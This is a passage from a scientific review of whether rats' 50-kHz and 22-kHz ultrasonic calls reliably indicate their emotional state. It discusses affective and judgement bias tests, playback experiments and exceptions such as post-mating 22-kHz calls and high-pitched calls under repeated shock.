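The rat's score is the percentage of choices for A, minus the 50% expected by chance:

$$\text{bias} = 100 \times \frac{\text{choices of A}}{\text{all choices}} - 50$$

A rat that chose A in 20 of 30 trials would score about 17. Because both materials led to the same food, a consistent preference for A suggests that the rat was in a better state when it learned about A. The rat chooses on a later day, after any immediate excitement from the tickling has passed.

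In *Rat 50 kHz calls reflect graded tickling-induced positive emotion*, Hinchcliffe, Mendl and Robinson (2020) gave this test to 16 male rats. Each rat had two learning sessions after 30 seconds of tickling and two after a control procedure. They counted each rat's 50-kHz calls during the tickling.

On average, the rats preferred the material they had learned about after tickling ($p = 0.0003$). Rats that had called more preferred it more strongly. The correlation was 0.89, so differences in calling accounted for about 79% of the variation in preference. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.71 to 0.96, so the link is probably strong despite the small sample.

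A week later, the researchers measured how long each rat took to approach the experimenter's hand. Rats with a stronger preference tended to approach sooner ($r = -0.47$), as did rats that had called more ($r = -0.42$), but neither correlation was significant. With 16 rats, a correlation must be stronger than about 0.50 to be significant, so approach time may still be related to feeling. Calls predicted preference better than approach time did. Williams's test, which compares correlations from the same rats, gives $p \approx 0.01$ for the difference. The week's delay may have weakened the link between approach time and preference.

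This is some of the strongest evidence that calling reflects how good tickling is for an individual rat. Arousal alone is a poor explanation, because unpleasant treatments can also be arousing but shift the bias in the opposite direction. Arousal could still have contributed. If tickling was pleasant for most of the rats, the more excited ones might have both called more and remembered the material better.

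People may laugh and smile in a genuine-looking way when tickled, whether or not they are enjoying it. Hinchcliffe and colleagues therefore suggest that rats' calls may be less like the laughter of tickled people than earlier researchers proposed. If so, the calls would be a better measure of pleasure than laughter is.

Hinchcliffe and colleagues call the affective bias test a "ground truth", but researchers first had to validate it. They had checked it with drugs, hormones, immune challenges and changes in the rats' surroundings, and the results matched their predictions. The test therefore depends on assumptions about how those treatments make rats feel, but not on any assumption about calls. The 2020 experiment covered only tickling, in males of one strain. Hinchcliffe and colleagues propose using the same test for play, mating and fighting, and for 22-kHz calls.

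### How a rat treats an ambiguous cue

People's moods affect how they interpret unclear information. *Cognitive bias in rats evoked by ultrasonic vocalizations suggests emotional contagion* (Saito, Yuki and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of words that sound alike, such as "die" and "dye", which anxious people tend to interpret more negatively. The *judgement bias test* applies the same idea to animals. An experimenter trains an animal to respond one way to a cue for something good and another way to a cue for something bad, then presents a cue halfway between them. Researchers call the animal optimistic if it responds to the halfway cue as it does to the good one, and pessimistic if it responds as it does to the bad one.

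Rygula, Pluta and Popik (2012), in *Laughing Rats Are Optimistic*, trained 26 male rats to press the left lever for sugar water after one tone and the right lever to prevent an electric shock after another. The tones were 2 and 9 kHz. On two consecutive days, the researchers either tickled each rat for 30 seconds or held it in the same position without tickling it. Immediately afterwards, they tested it with the two familiar tones and ten presentations of a 5-kHz tone. Their optimism index was the proportion of responses on the sugar lever minus the proportion on the shock-avoidance lever, so seven sugar responses and three avoidance responses would give an index of 0.4.

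Tickling made no significant difference to optimism across all the rats. The researchers split the rats in half by how much they had called when tickled. The high callers averaged 60 calls in 30 seconds and the low callers five. After tickling, the high callers were more optimistic than they were after being held ($p = 0.010$) and more optimistic than the low callers ($p = 0.019$).

The high callers were compared with themselves, so a naturally optimistic temperament cannot explain the result. Greater activity cannot easily explain it either, because both responses were lever presses and the rats responded to the familiar tones as before. But splitting the rats into halves treats a rat that made 22 calls the same as one that made 134, so it does not show whether more calls go with more optimism.

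Unlike Hinchcliffe's group, Rygula and colleagues assumed that the calls measured positive affect and used them to validate the judgement bias test. Anyone who cites their result as validation of the calls must instead assume that the judgement bias test works.

That assumption is not entirely safe. Neville, King and colleagues (2020), in *Reward and punisher experience alter rodent decision-making in a judgement bias task*, used a version in which a rat hears a tone after putting its snout into a food trough. If the rat stays for two seconds, it gets a sugar pellet after one tone and a puff of air after the other. If it withdraws, it gets neither. Suppose the rat expects a pellet with probability $p$, values the pellet at $R$ and dislikes the puff by an amount $P$. Staying is worthwhile when

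$$pR > (1-p)P, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{P}{R+P}$$

If the pellet matters twice as much as the puff, the rat should stay whenever it thinks a pellet is more than one-third likely. If the pellet loses half its value, that threshold rises to one half. The rat would then look more pessimistic even though its expectations had not changed.

Neville and colleagues gave 14 rats sugar pellets or air puffs before the test. Rats that had just received sugar pellets were more cautious than rats that had just received air puffs, which is the opposite of what the usual interpretation predicts. Fullness probably doesn't explain the difference, because the rats could get at most 36 pellets in the session and had eaten more than that in training. The researchers suggest that unpleasant experiences may make food more valuable. Alternatively, the rats may have felt relief on leaving the place with the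 air puffs and disappointment on leaving the place with the sugar.

When calls and measures of optimism disagree, either could be wrong. Agreement between them is more informative if the affective bias test, which has been validated separately, produces the same result.

### What rats do when they hear calls

Researchers can learn what the calls mean to other rats by playing recordings to them. In *Ultrasonic Communication in Rats*, Wöhr and Schwarting (2007) placed young rats one at a time on a maze with arms radiating from the centre. The rats became more active and approached the loudspeaker when it played 50-kHz calls, but not when it played 22-kHz calls. According to *Contingent Social Interaction Does Not Prevent Habituation towards Playback*, studies have repeatedly shown this approach in both sexes and in two common strains.

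*Social Behavior and Ultrasonic Vocalizations in a Genetic Rat Model* reports that rats usually approach playback of 50-kHz calls within seconds and often search the area after the sound stops. Playback of 22-kHz calls makes them less active, and can make them freeze or move away. Noise with the same timing and loudness as the 50-kHz calls does not attract rats, so they are not just responding to any high-pitched sound. According to *Response Calls Evoked by Playback of Natural 50-kHz Ultrasonic Vocalizations in Rats*, heart rate rises as rats approach 50-kHz calls and falls as they become still during 22-kHz calls. The 50-kHz calls also trigger dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens, while 22-kHz calls increase activity in the amygdala, a region involved in responses to threat.

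These findings fit with the fact that rats will work to hear trills. Researchers can use the same method on unusual calls, such as the 44-kHz calls that Olszyński and colleagues recorded. But alarm calls do not always frighten listeners. In *Experience modulates vicarious freezing in rats*, researchers recorded calls from pairs in which one rat watched another receive shocks. Experienced witnesses did not freeze when they heard these recordings, although witnesses did freeze when they were with a shocked rat.

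A rat's response to hearing a call, like its working to hear trills, is evidence of what the call usually predicts, not of how the caller feels.

One widely used recording of 50-kHz calls, in *Response Calls*, came from an adult male exploring a cage that smelled of a recently removed cage mate. That rat might have been curious, expectant or lonely. Other rats would approach the sound in any of these cases, as long as it signalled company, so their approach does not show what he felt.

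Rats often reply to calls they hear, but their replies are not always clearly positive. In one group from *Response Calls*, 23 of 24 young rats replied to 50-kHz playback. Most replies across the experiments were long calls at about 30 kHz, closer to alarm calls than to typical 50-kHz calls. Many rats began with high calls and soon switched to lower ones. They may have become frustrated because they could hear another rat but not find it.

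In *Playback of Alarm and Appetitive Calls*, by contrast, rats replied mostly with 50-kHz calls. They replied more to 50-kHz than to 22-kHz playback, at rates that could exceed 60 calls a minute. The researchers had handled these rats more often beforehand and tested them in cages like their home cages, which probably made them less stressed. The same recording can therefore produce different replies depending on the listener's state.

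### Does hearing calls change a rat's mood?

A stronger claim is that calls produce *emotional contagion*, in which one animal comes to share another's emotional state. *The social life of Norway rats (Rattus norvegicus)* notes that rats might respond to another's emotion through either contagion or learned associations, and that researchers do not know which. Either could make a rat approach or freeze when it hears a call, so some experiments have combined playback with a separate measure of the listener's emotional state.

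Saito and colleagues used the judgement bias test. They trained 12 male rats to press one lever after one tone to get sugar water, and another lever after a different tone to avoid a loud noise. Before each test, the rats spent 20 minutes hearing 50-kHz calls, 22-kHz calls or no calls. Each rat experienced all three conditions, at least a week apart. The researchers then played three ambiguous tones, five times each.

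After 50-kHz calls, the rats were more optimistic about the middle tone than after silence ($p < 0.01$). After 22-kHz calls, they were more pessimistic about the tone closest to the one that signalled noise ($p < 0.05$). But 50-kHz calls had no clear effect on that tone, and the effect of 22-kHz calls on the middle tone did not reach significance. *Watching others in a positive state does not induce optimism bias* also points out this uneven pattern.

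The statistics may overstate how certain the effects are. The published analysis has 96 error degrees of freedom, a measure of the independent information available to estimate chance variation. A standard repeated-measures analysis comparing three conditions in 12 rats would have $(3-1)(12-1) = 22$.

Two later experiments found no effect of playback on optimism. One was Neville and colleagues' experiment, in which some sessions began with recorded calls instead of sugar or air puffs. The other was *Balancing consistency and flexibility*, published in 2026, which used Saito's own recordings. Its researchers trained 22 female rats to find half a honey-flavoured cereal loop in one arm of a maze and a loop soaked in bitter quinine in another. They then opened an arm in between and timed how long each rat took to reach the bowl at its end. One of their measures allowed for the fact that some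 rats run faster than others:

$$\text{relative latency} = \frac{t_{\text{middle}} - t_{\text{good}}}{t_{\text{bad}} - t_{\text{good}}}$$

A value near 0 means the rat ran to the middle bowl as quickly as to the good one, and a value near 1 means it ran as slowly as to the bad one. Before any playback, the rats' scores were somewhat consistent from one test to the next. The researchers then played 50-kHz calls to 11 of the rats and 22-kHz calls to the other 11. The two groups did not differ significantly in optimism, or in anxiety-like behaviour in three further tests.

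| Source | Rats | Silent comparison | Effect of playback on optimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saito and colleagues | 12 males living alone | yes | differed between 50-kHz and 22-kHz calls |
| Neville and colleagues | 14 males living in pairs | no | none detected |
| *Balancing consistency and flexibility* | 22 females living in groups of four | no | none detected |

Neville and colleagues suggest that rats that live alone may respond more strongly to the sound of other rats. The females in the 2026 experiment also heard the calls for only ten minutes before each test, half as long as Saito's rats, and may have grown used to them over three days of testing. Neither later experiment had a silent condition, so neither could detect an effect that both types of call shared, such as general arousal. With only 11 rats per group, the 2026 experiment could also have missed a moderate effect. Still, the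 evidence that calls make listeners optimistic or pessimistic so far comes from one small experiment.

Bartsoen, Vloeberghs and colleagues (2026), in *Positive emotional contagion by laughter-like 50-kHz ultrasonic vocalizations in rats*, measured the startle reflex, a flinch at a sudden loud noise that needs no training. Signals of danger strengthen the flinch, and signals of reward weaken it. The researchers tested 24 rats in one experiment and 32 in another, with equal numbers of males and females, as juveniles and again as young adults.

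In both experiments, playback of 50-kHz calls weakened the startle reflex in both sexes and at both ages. Playback of 22-kHz calls did not reliably strengthen it, even in the second experiment, when the researchers removed the background noise they had added to those recordings in the first.

The effect of 50-kHz calls on startle is much more consistent than the effects on optimism, but it may not reflect pleasure. Drugs that reduce anxiety also weaken startle, so the calls may have reassured the rats instead. Bartsoen and colleagues argue for positive affect partly because the young rats replied with 50-kHz calls, which had more frequency modulation than the calls they made in the other conditions. Rats that replied more also showed a larger drop in startle. This argument assumes that 50-kHz calls indicate positive affect, so the experiment cannot independently validate them as a measure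 of it.

The sound itself might also have weakened the reflex, since rats startle less at a loud noise if they hear a weaker sound just before it. The 22-kHz calls had no such effect, which counts against this explanation, but those calls are much longer and have a different rhythm. The main comparison was background noise without calls. Noise bursts that matched the 50-kHz calls in timing and loudness would be a better control.

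### Can rats learn the opposite meanings?

Hakataya, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *Operant Discrimination Of Emotional Calls In Rats*, raise the possibility that the calls' associations with good and bad states affect how readily rats learn tasks that require telling the calls apart. If rats are born treating 50-kHz calls as good and 22-kHz calls as bad, they should find it harder to learn the opposite associations. One way to test this would be to compare how quickly some rats learn that each call signals its natural outcome, such as food after 50-kHz calls, with how quickly others learn the reverse.

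If both groups learned equally fast, that would be evidence against a strong, fixed link between each call and its meaning, because such a link should make reversed pairings hard or impossible to learn. But a small experiment could easily miss a weaker link. Suppose, for illustration, that five rats were trained on natural pairings and four on reversed ones, and that the natural pairings gave an advantage of one standard deviation, meaning that the average difference between the groups was as large as the typical variation between rats. An ordinary $t$-test would miss that advantage about three times in four. The advantage would have to be about 2.2 standard deviations for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

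Training could also override an innate response. A rat might be wary of 22-kHz calls at first but lose this wariness once the calls had repeatedly led to something good. An innate response would therefore be easier to detect in the first few trials, before the rats had learned much about the outcomes, than in the total time they took to learn.

Even a large experiment in which rats learned both kinds of pairing equally fast would only provide evidence about the rats that hear the calls, not those that make them. Rats might have to learn what 22-kHz calls mean and still make them automatically when afraid. They could also respond innately to a call that other rats make for several reasons. Evidence that rats learn what the calls mean would therefore weaken the case for contagion, but it would not show that calls are a poor measure of the caller's feelings.

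### People judging slowed-down calls

Maier, Ishiyama and colleagues (2026), in *Humans correctly assign emotional valence of rat vocalizations*, tested whether people could tell positive calls from negative ones. To make the calls audible to humans, they slowed the recordings by 95%, which lowered the pitch to a twentieth of the original, then restored the original length and rhythm without changing the pitch.

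Ten people first heard one recording of each type and chose between fear, sadness, joy and satisfaction. All ten chose a negative emotion for the 22-kHz calls and a positive one for the 50-kHz calls. In a second experiment, 19 other people heard new recordings, each at three different pitches, with "concern" replacing "sadness". The estimated chance of a correct answer was 0.89, compared with 0.5 for guessing. People made mistakes only at the higher and lower pitches, and more often with 50-kHz calls than with 22-kHz ones.

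Pitch alone does not explain these judgements. Most people still heard the highest version of the 22-kHz calls as negative, even though it was at about 4 kHz, above the middle version of the 50-kHz calls at about 3 kHz. Rhythm may explain more. The 22-kHz recording contained four long calls in about eight seconds, and the 50-kHz recording contained 30 short ones. People might associate quick, varied sounds with happiness and slow, drawn-out ones with sadness or fear, whatever animal made them.

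The evidence is also narrower than the number of listeners suggests, because everyone in each experiment heard the same single recording of each type. The results show that people agree about those recordings, but not that they would judge other calls correctly. The second group always heard the middle pitch first, so the order may have contributed to the differences between pitches. Maier and colleagues recommend randomising the order in future.

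More importantly, an answer counted as "correct" if it matched the valence that researchers already assign to that type of call. The 50-kHz calls in the second experiment came from a tickled rat and the 22-kHz calls from rats exposed to cat urine, but the listeners had no independent information about how those animals felt. In the first experiment, both recordings came from one rat whose prefrontal cortex researchers had stimulated, so even the situation gave little indication of how it felt.

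Playback could provide better evidence about callers if researchers measured the callers' affect separately. They could record many rats during tickling, give each one the affective bias test, and play the recordings to other rats or to people who did not know the scores. If listeners responded more positively to rats with a stronger positive bias, even when the recordings contained equal numbers of calls, the sounds would carry information about affect beyond the call rate.

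## Cases that break the pattern

Rats sometimes make 22-kHz calls when nothing threatens them and high-pitched calls when something does. Some of these exceptions disappear when researchers sort calls by length and shape as well as pitch. To interpret the others, a researcher needs to know what the rat was doing, what had just happened to it and which animals were nearby.

### 22-kHz calls after mating

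A male rat starts making long 22-kHz calls about 30 to 40 seconds after his first ejaculation and usually stops two to four minutes later. Barfield and Geyer (1972), in *Sexual Behavior*, found that the calls continue for about three quarters of the refractory period, the interval before he mates again. While calling, he does not start mating of his own accord.

Male rats make 22-kHz calls in the minutes after ejaculation. They also come to prefer a place they associate with ejaculation, which makes it rewarding by the standard researchers apply to tickling and drugs. This is a problem for the view that 22-kHz calls always express a bad state. But a place preference reflects the whole experience, and the minutes after ejaculation could be unpleasant even if mating is not, so evidence about those minutes is more useful.

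Bialy, Bogacki-Rychlik and colleagues (2016), in *Modulation of 22-khz postejaculatory vocalizations by conditioning to new place*, recorded male rats after ejaculation in a clean chamber not associated with mating. In the first session, the males hardly called and often reared up on their hind legs. From the second session to the fourth, they called for longer and reared less. Once they were used to the chamber, the smell of unfamiliar males shortened their calling, but the smell of familiar males did not. The mating chamber and the presence of a female lengthened their calling.

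Alarm calls should become more common in a strange place or near the smell of rivals, but the calls male rats make after mating do not. The researchers conclude that these calls express a positive, relaxed state. However, a male may call less in a strange chamber because he is busy exploring it, whatever he feels, since he cannot make these calls while sniffing. Sirotin, Costa and Laplagne (2014), in *Rodent ultrasonic vocalizations are bound to active sniffing behavior*, measured active sniffing at five to ten breaths a second. That leaves less than a fifth of a second for each breath out, and a call after mating typically lasts about a second.

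Barfield and Geyer favoured a different account in *The ultrasonic postejaculatory vocalization and postejaculatory refractory period of the male rat* (1975), concluding that the calls reflect a state of inhibition. Slow, sleep-like waves dominated the males' brain activity while they called. Electric shocks could prompt a male to mate again, but only after his calling had stopped. This is the best-supported account because brain waves and responses to shock do not depend on any assumption about what the calls mean. But it does not establish whether the males' feelings are positive or negative, since a drowsy, unresponsive male could be content or miserable.

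Some drug results also point to low arousal. Bialy, Podobinska and colleagues (2019), in *Distinct classes of low frequency ultrasonic vocalizations in rats during sexual interactions*, cite experiments in which a drug that acts on serotonin receptors suppressed the calls at a dose that increases sexual arousal. Drugs that mimic dopamine also reduced them. Bialy and colleagues adopt Bell's 1974 proposal that 22-kHz calls mark an abrupt fall in arousal. They apply it to fear as well, citing a 2003 experiment by Jelen and colleagues in which rats stopped calling during a danger signal and started again during a safety signal. Jelen's group took the calls as a sign of anxiety, but if Bell was right, some 22-kHz calls in shock experiments could mark the start of relief.

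The calls might also be a message. Barfield and Geyer suggested in 1972 that 22-kHz calls generally act as "desist-contact signals", telling other rats to keep away. Brudzynski notes that sexually experienced females leave a calling male, but other observations fit this idea less well. An early report described females standing still during the calls, a later one found no link between the calls and what females did, and the females in Bialy and colleagues' 2019 experiment mostly explored. According to *The Sexual Motivation of Male Rats as a Tool in Animal Models* (2019), males call for significantly longer when a female is present. A request to be left alone would explain that, but not why males call more as they get used to an empty chamber.

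These accounts are compatible, because a male could be content, drowsy and unwilling to be disturbed. Researchers could test whether the state is positive by placing males in one chamber only while they are calling after ejaculation and in another only after the calling has ended. A later preference for the first chamber would be evidence that the calling period itself is positive, separate from the mating before it.

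### Can the sound identify a relaxed male?

Calls would be easier to interpret if a relaxed male sounded different from a frightened one. Bialy and colleagues compared calls from two sexual situations. They recorded seven males after ejaculation, and nine males placed one at a time in a chamber where a barrier with offset holes let them see, smell and hear a female but not reach her. The males had previously mated in that chamber, so the researchers assumed that the barrier would frustrate them.

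| | After ejaculation | Behind the barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Males that made low-pitched calls | 7 of 7 | 5 of 9 |
| Low-pitched calls | 327 | 296 |
| Usual form | one part, near 22 kHz | two parts, starting near 45 kHz and dropping below 35 kHz |
| Average duration | about 1.1 seconds | about 0.7 seconds |
| Usual behaviour while calling | staying still, sometimes grooming | sniffing the holes or exploring |

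After ejaculation, 310 of the 327 calls had only one part, and two males made the other 17. Earlier work found that low-pitched calls occur mostly in a male's first barrier test and only occasionally once he knows the situation, which is consistent with frustration at an unexpected obstacle. But Bialy and colleagues inferred both relaxation and frustration from the situation and the males' behaviour, and did not measure feeling separately. They also could not rule out that females made some of the calls.

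The two-part calls suggest that a male's expectations have been disappointed, but a flat 22-kHz call is harder to interpret. Bialy and colleagues found that 81% of the one-part calls after ejaculation varied by no more than 1 kHz. Alarm calls are also long and flat, though, and Brudzynski describes calls after mating as sometimes less constant in pitch than alarm calls. A laboratory therefore needs to know whether a male has just mated, because it cannot rely on flatness to tell whether he is relaxed or frightened.

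Two-part calls also raise a problem for Brudzynski's theory of two opposed arousal systems. Bialy and colleagues cite a 2017 experiment by Hernandez and colleagues in which rats joined a trill to a 22-kHz sound in a single breath. Either the rats switched systems mid-breath, as the theory would require, or the pitch of a call can change without a change of emotional state.

### Long, high calls during repeated shock

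Treating every call above 32 kHz as positive would misclassify some calls made by frightened rats. Olszyński and colleagues gave 46 male Wistar rats ten foot shocks each. Forty-one rats made long 22-kHz calls, and 32 of those also made long calls at a much higher, nearly constant pitch. The researchers named these 44-kHz calls, although their pitch ranged from about 32 to 52 kHz.

On average, 44-kHz calls made up 1.2% of a rat's calls after the first shock, 8.8% after the fifth, 19.4% after the ninth and 15.5% after the tenth. Rats varied widely, and in three of them these calls made up more than 95% of all calls in at least one interval between shocks. One of the three made 265 calls in such an interval, 263 of them at 44 kHz. A program that sorted calls by pitch would have classified that rat's response to repeated shock as almost entirely positive.

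Rats that went through the same procedures without shock made almost no 44-kHz calls: four out of 4,126 in one set of experiments and none in another. Shocked rats also froze while making these calls. In the 21 rats with suitable recordings, freezing took up 50% of the time in ten-second periods containing only 44-kHz calls, 40% in periods with only 22-kHz calls, and 34% in periods without calls. The difference between the two call types was not significant.

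The researchers then played recordings of the calls to rats that had never been shocked. Their heart rates fell during 22-kHz and 44-kHz playback and rose during 50-kHz playback. The rats called more after 44-kHz playback, which they did not do after 22-kHz playback, but much less than after 50-kHz playback. One group heard both the 22-kHz and 44-kHz recordings, while another heard the 50-kHz recording, so hearing two unpleasant sounds in a row may have exaggerated the difference from the response to 50-kHz calls.

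### Stronger fear, fatigue or physics?

Olszyński and colleagues suggest that 44-kHz calls express a more intense negative state than 22-kHz calls, because they appear late in a series of shocks and partly replace the 22-kHz calls. In the paper's published reviews, one reviewer doubted that the evidence supports this. Rats froze about as much with either call, so the freezing results don't show whether one reflects a more intense state.

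Olszyński and colleagues argue against tiredness building up over ten shocks as an explanation for the 44-kHz calls. High-pitched calls take more muscular effort than low ones, and the 44-kHz calls stayed as loud over several shocks while the 22-kHz calls became quieter. When the 44-kHz calls first became common, they were about as long as the 22-kHz calls.

These are good arguments against simple exhaustion, but some details are less clear. The 44-kHz calls were louder than the 22-kHz calls only after the researchers corrected for the microphone's sensitivity to sound from different angles. The 44-kHz calls also shortened from an average of 775 ms after the fourth shock to 620 ms after the tenth. A tired rat might lose fine control of its larynx while it still had the strength to call.

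The size of the jump in pitch suggests that the mechanics of calling play a part. In 14 rats that clearly switched from low to high calls, the high calls had about 1.48 times the pitch of the low ones. Calls that jumped partway through had similar ratios, averaging 1.53 for upward steps and 1.59 for downward ones. A whistle can jump between pitches, so a gradual increase in effort or tension could change the call suddenly without an equally sudden change in feeling.

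The same reviewer questioned whether 44-kHz calls are a separate type, preferring to say that aversive calls sometimes occur at higher pitches. Olszyński and colleagues had used a clustering program to group calls by pitch and duration, and the reviewer pointed out that they had already defined 44-kHz calls by those two features. The researchers replied that pitch and duration define the other call types too, yet only the 44-kHz calls formed a separate cluster.

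This dispute matters little for judging a rat's state, because both sides treat the calls as aversive. The practical remedy is to measure duration. Olszyński and colleagues classified a call as 44-kHz if its main pitch was above 32 kHz and it lasted more than 150 ms. When they checked the results by eye, they found 308 errors among 140,149 calls. Even if all 308 had been among the 10,445 calls labelled 44-kHz, only about 3% of those labels would have been wrong. The rule may work less well in other strains, and it hasn't been properly tested in females, since all the rats were male.

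Calls close to the cutoff need similar care. *Novel 31-kHz calls emitted by female Lewis rats during social isolation* (2023) describes calls that would count as 50-kHz calls in a laboratory that divides its recordings at 30 kHz, but as 22-kHz calls in one that uses 32 kHz, another common cutoff.

### Flat calls when a companion leaves

Rats make flat calls after losing a cage mate. Researchers usually explain these calls as a way to maintain contact, and treat only frequency-modulated (FM) calls as a sign of positive feeling.

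Brudzynski reports that rats call to familiar companions even when none are nearby. The more fresh scent traces a rat finds, the more it calls, and these calls are usually frequency-modulated, the type that researchers most often treat as positive.

A rat that smells traces of a companion might expect a reunion, in which case its FM calls would still reflect pleasant anticipation. Or it might miss company and be searching for it. Researchers could compare rats that always meet a companion after smelling its traces with rats that never do. If the calls express anticipation, they should fade in the second group as the rats learn that no companion is coming. If the calls persist, they would look more like attempts to make contact.

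Researchers should record when they last moved or separated the animals. A rat taken from its cage mates just before a test might call a great deal because of the separation, and researchers would mistakenly attribute the calls to a drug given at the same time.

### Flat calls during ordinary meals

Rats can call while eating food other than chocolate. *Rats chirp with their mouth full* (2023) describes an experiment with 16 adult males that had gone 17 hours without food, mostly during their normal resting hours. For ten minutes, they could smell but not eat food pellets in a closed tea ball. They could then eat the pellets for ten minutes.

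The total number of calls fell modestly, from 778 before the meal to 652 during it, but the mix of frequencies changed more. Calls at 35 to 45 kHz rose from 31% to 63% of the total, while those at 50 kHz or above fell from 43% to 17%. Rats made 43% of their flat calls while chewing (124 of 287), compared with 20% of their other calls (74 of 365).

The researchers checked that these sounds were not the noise of breaking food. When they broke pellets by hand, they recorded only sharp cracks spread across all frequencies. The flat calls began before such cracks and continued after them.

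Flat calls at meals seem to be a more reliable sign that a rat is eating than of how much it likes the food. They could express enjoyment, since hungry rats find food rewarding, but rats made similar numbers of calls of each type with low-protein and high-protein pellets. In Murata and colleagues' experiment, flat calls also did not differ significantly between chocolate and chow.

Rats do not need ultrasonic calls to pass on a food preference, because they can do so through the smell of their breath. Brudzynski describes an experiment in which surgically silenced rats that had eaten a particular food still influenced other rats' choices. The calls might still serve another purpose, such as signalling that the food already has an owner.

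Even as a sign of eating, a flat call is weaker than it first appears. In the home-cage recordings by Takahashi and colleagues, 375 of the 384 calls made during feeding, or 98%, fell into the cluster near 40 kHz, which consisted mostly of flat calls. But rats also made 136 calls of this kind while moving about and 200 while fighting. The probability that such a call came from feeding was therefore

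$$P(\text{feeding}\mid\text{40-kHz call})=\frac{375}{375+136+200}\approx 0.53$$

Only about half of these calls occur while the rats are eating.

### 50-kHz calls in fights

Takahashi and colleagues recorded 853 calls during behaviour they classified as fighting. Only 319 were in the low cluster near 25 kHz. Another 200 were near 40 kHz and 334 near 60 kHz, so 63% were in the range that researchers often treat as positive.

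Some of that "fighting" may have been friendly. The category included grooming another rat as well as attack jumps and submissive postures. The rats were also young adult cage mates, so rough play could have contributed. Takahashi and colleagues acknowledge that attackers' and defenders' calls were mixed together. The higher-pitched calls were the most common when one rat stood upright in an offensive posture.

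Intruder rats make 50-kHz calls before losing to a resident, although these calls are linked with positive feeling. Brudzynski's review attributes most 50-kHz calls in fights to the attacker and most 22-kHz calls to the defeated rat. That would be consistent with the link if attacking is rewarding, but it would not explain the intruders' calls, since the resident is usually the attacker. Intruders also did most of the calling when wire mesh kept the two rats apart.

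An intruder might call because it is highly aroused or because it is trying to avoid a fight. Brudzynski suggests that 50-kHz calls during play can calm a partner and keep the encounter from turning aggressive, especially when the rats do not know each other. A nervous intruder might call for the same reason. If so, FM calls could come from a rat that feels threatened.

Researchers could test separately whether attacking is rewarding, by checking whether residents press a lever for access to an intruder or prefer a place where they have won fights. If the residents that worked hardest for a fight also made the most FM calls, the results would still fit a link between FM calls and positive affect. If most FM calls came from intruders that tried to escape whenever they could, that would be a serious counterexample.

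Researchers can tell little about how either rat feels from the total number of 50-kHz calls in a fight. They can learn more from a recording if they identify which rat made each call and separate the calls made before the first attack, during the struggle and after one rat has lost.

### Particular calls with particular movements

A group led by Sergio Pellis and David Euston at the University of Lethbridge asked whether particular movements go with particular calls. In *Specific 50-kHz vocalizations are tightly linked to particular types of behavior* (Burke, Kisko and colleagues, 2017), young male rats spent two minutes alone in a box each day before a familiar playmate joined them. Because each rat was alone for those two minutes, the calls were certain to be its own.

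The researchers went through the videos frame by frame and coded 2,946 actions and 4,272 calls from 18 rats. Trills and walking are both common, so they will often coincide by chance. To allow for this, the researchers moved every call in a session to a random time and counted the coincidences again, repeating the process 10,000 times. They then calculated

$$z=\frac{\text{actual coincidences}-\text{average after shuffling}}{\text{standard deviation after shuffling}}$$

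A large positive $z$ means that a call and an action occur together more often than chance would predict. The researchers did two analyses, with different people coding the recordings. Several links appeared in both:

| Action and call | $z$ in the first analysis | $z$ in the second analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Jumping and composite calls | 7.9 | 8.8 |
| Jumping and split calls | 3.7 | 6.3 |
| Walking and trills | 4.4 | 8.3 |
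| Walking and trills with jumps | 5.5 | 6.6 |

Rats were mostly silent while resting, rearing or exploring on the spot, but the researchers report that 96% of runs and 93% of jumps had a call within 100 ms of their start. They got these totals by adding the percentages for separate call types, so a run that began with two types would count twice and the true figures may be lower.

The exact $z$ values may be inflated. Rats call in bursts, and moving each call independently breaks up the bursts, which makes chance coincidences look more regular than they are. The two coders agreed on only 36% of calls when they classified the same recordings, but on 98% when the researchers treated trills, trills with jumps, complex calls and composite calls as one type. The contrast between composite calls in jumping and trills in walking therefore depends on a distinction that the coders often made differently.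 The link between jumping and split calls does not depend on that distinction.

These results add to the evidence against the idea that movement forces the calls out. If it did, the same movement should produce much the same sound, but runs began with several types of call, including trills (30% of the time), trills with jumps (23%) and composite calls (13%). A simple affect theory also does not explain why a rat should make one call when it walks and another when it jumps. Burke and colleagues note that a happier rat might both jump more and make more composite calls, but they describe this as an explanation after the fact.

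As the rats gained experience of play, both their calling and their movement changed. Between the first and seventh days, the average number of calls in two minutes rose from 93 to 182. The rats spent half as much time walking, running or jumping, but they ran and jumped more often. A researcher who measured only total movement would conclude that calling rose despite less activity, and would miss that more vigorous activity could explain the rise. Studies that use 50-kHz calls to measure feeling should therefore record the type of movement as well as its amount.

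Because 50-kHz calls are linked with movement, their absence is also weak evidence that a rat lacks positive feeling. Sirotin and colleagues found that rats make these calls during active sniffing and rarely during quiet breathing. A rat dozing comfortably beside its cage mates would make hardly any, so a measure based on them would miss calm contentment.

### Expressing a feeling or sending a message

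In the doctoral thesis *What Are They Good For?* (2022), Burke compared two theories of why rats make these calls. According to the affect theory, calls express a rat's emotional state. According to the social signal theory, rats use them to influence other rats. Burke concluded that some calls may indicate affect but that rats also use them to communicate.

*Rat 50 kHz Trill Calls Are Tied to the Expectation* links trills to expecting a playmate but not to expecting food, which is part of the case that trills are social signals. If they simply expressed pleasant anticipation, both rewards should have increased them. But food may have been a weaker reward for these rats, so the comparison would be more convincing if the rats had been willing to work equally hard for each.

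Burke also examined how calls affect the rat that hears them. When one rat in a pair had been surgically silenced, the researchers knew which animal was calling. They matched each call to what the other rat did over the next 900 ms, in 300 ms steps. Particular calls tended to precede particular responses, and Burke concluded that calls directly affect a partner's behaviour. However, rats also make particular movements as they call, so the partner may have reacted to seeing a jump rather than to hearing the call. Playing the same call at random moments would separate the effect of the call from that of the movement.

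Brudzynski describes an experiment in which pairs of rats had to poke their noses into holes at the same time to get sugar. Over 44 days, they succeeded more often and made more 50-kHz calls. Their performance got worse when a partition blocked sound between them and recovered when wire mesh replaced it. The rats probably used sound to coordinate, though the mesh may also have let them see and smell each other better.

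Experiments that silence rats give the social theory only weak support. Silencing had little consistent effect on mating or fighting, and Laplagne and Costa note that females approached calling males no more than silenced ones and chose them no more often as mates. Other signals, such as smell and posture, might have made up for the missing calls, but these results count against the idea that rats depend on the calls.

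The affect theory more easily explains why rats call when alone, as they do when given amphetamine or rewarding brain stimulation. It also explains why rats that call more while being tickled go on to show a stronger preference for what they learned during the tickling. A social theorist could reply that an excited rat calls out of habit even when alone, much as people gesture on the telephone. That is plausible, but the calls would still carry information about excitement.

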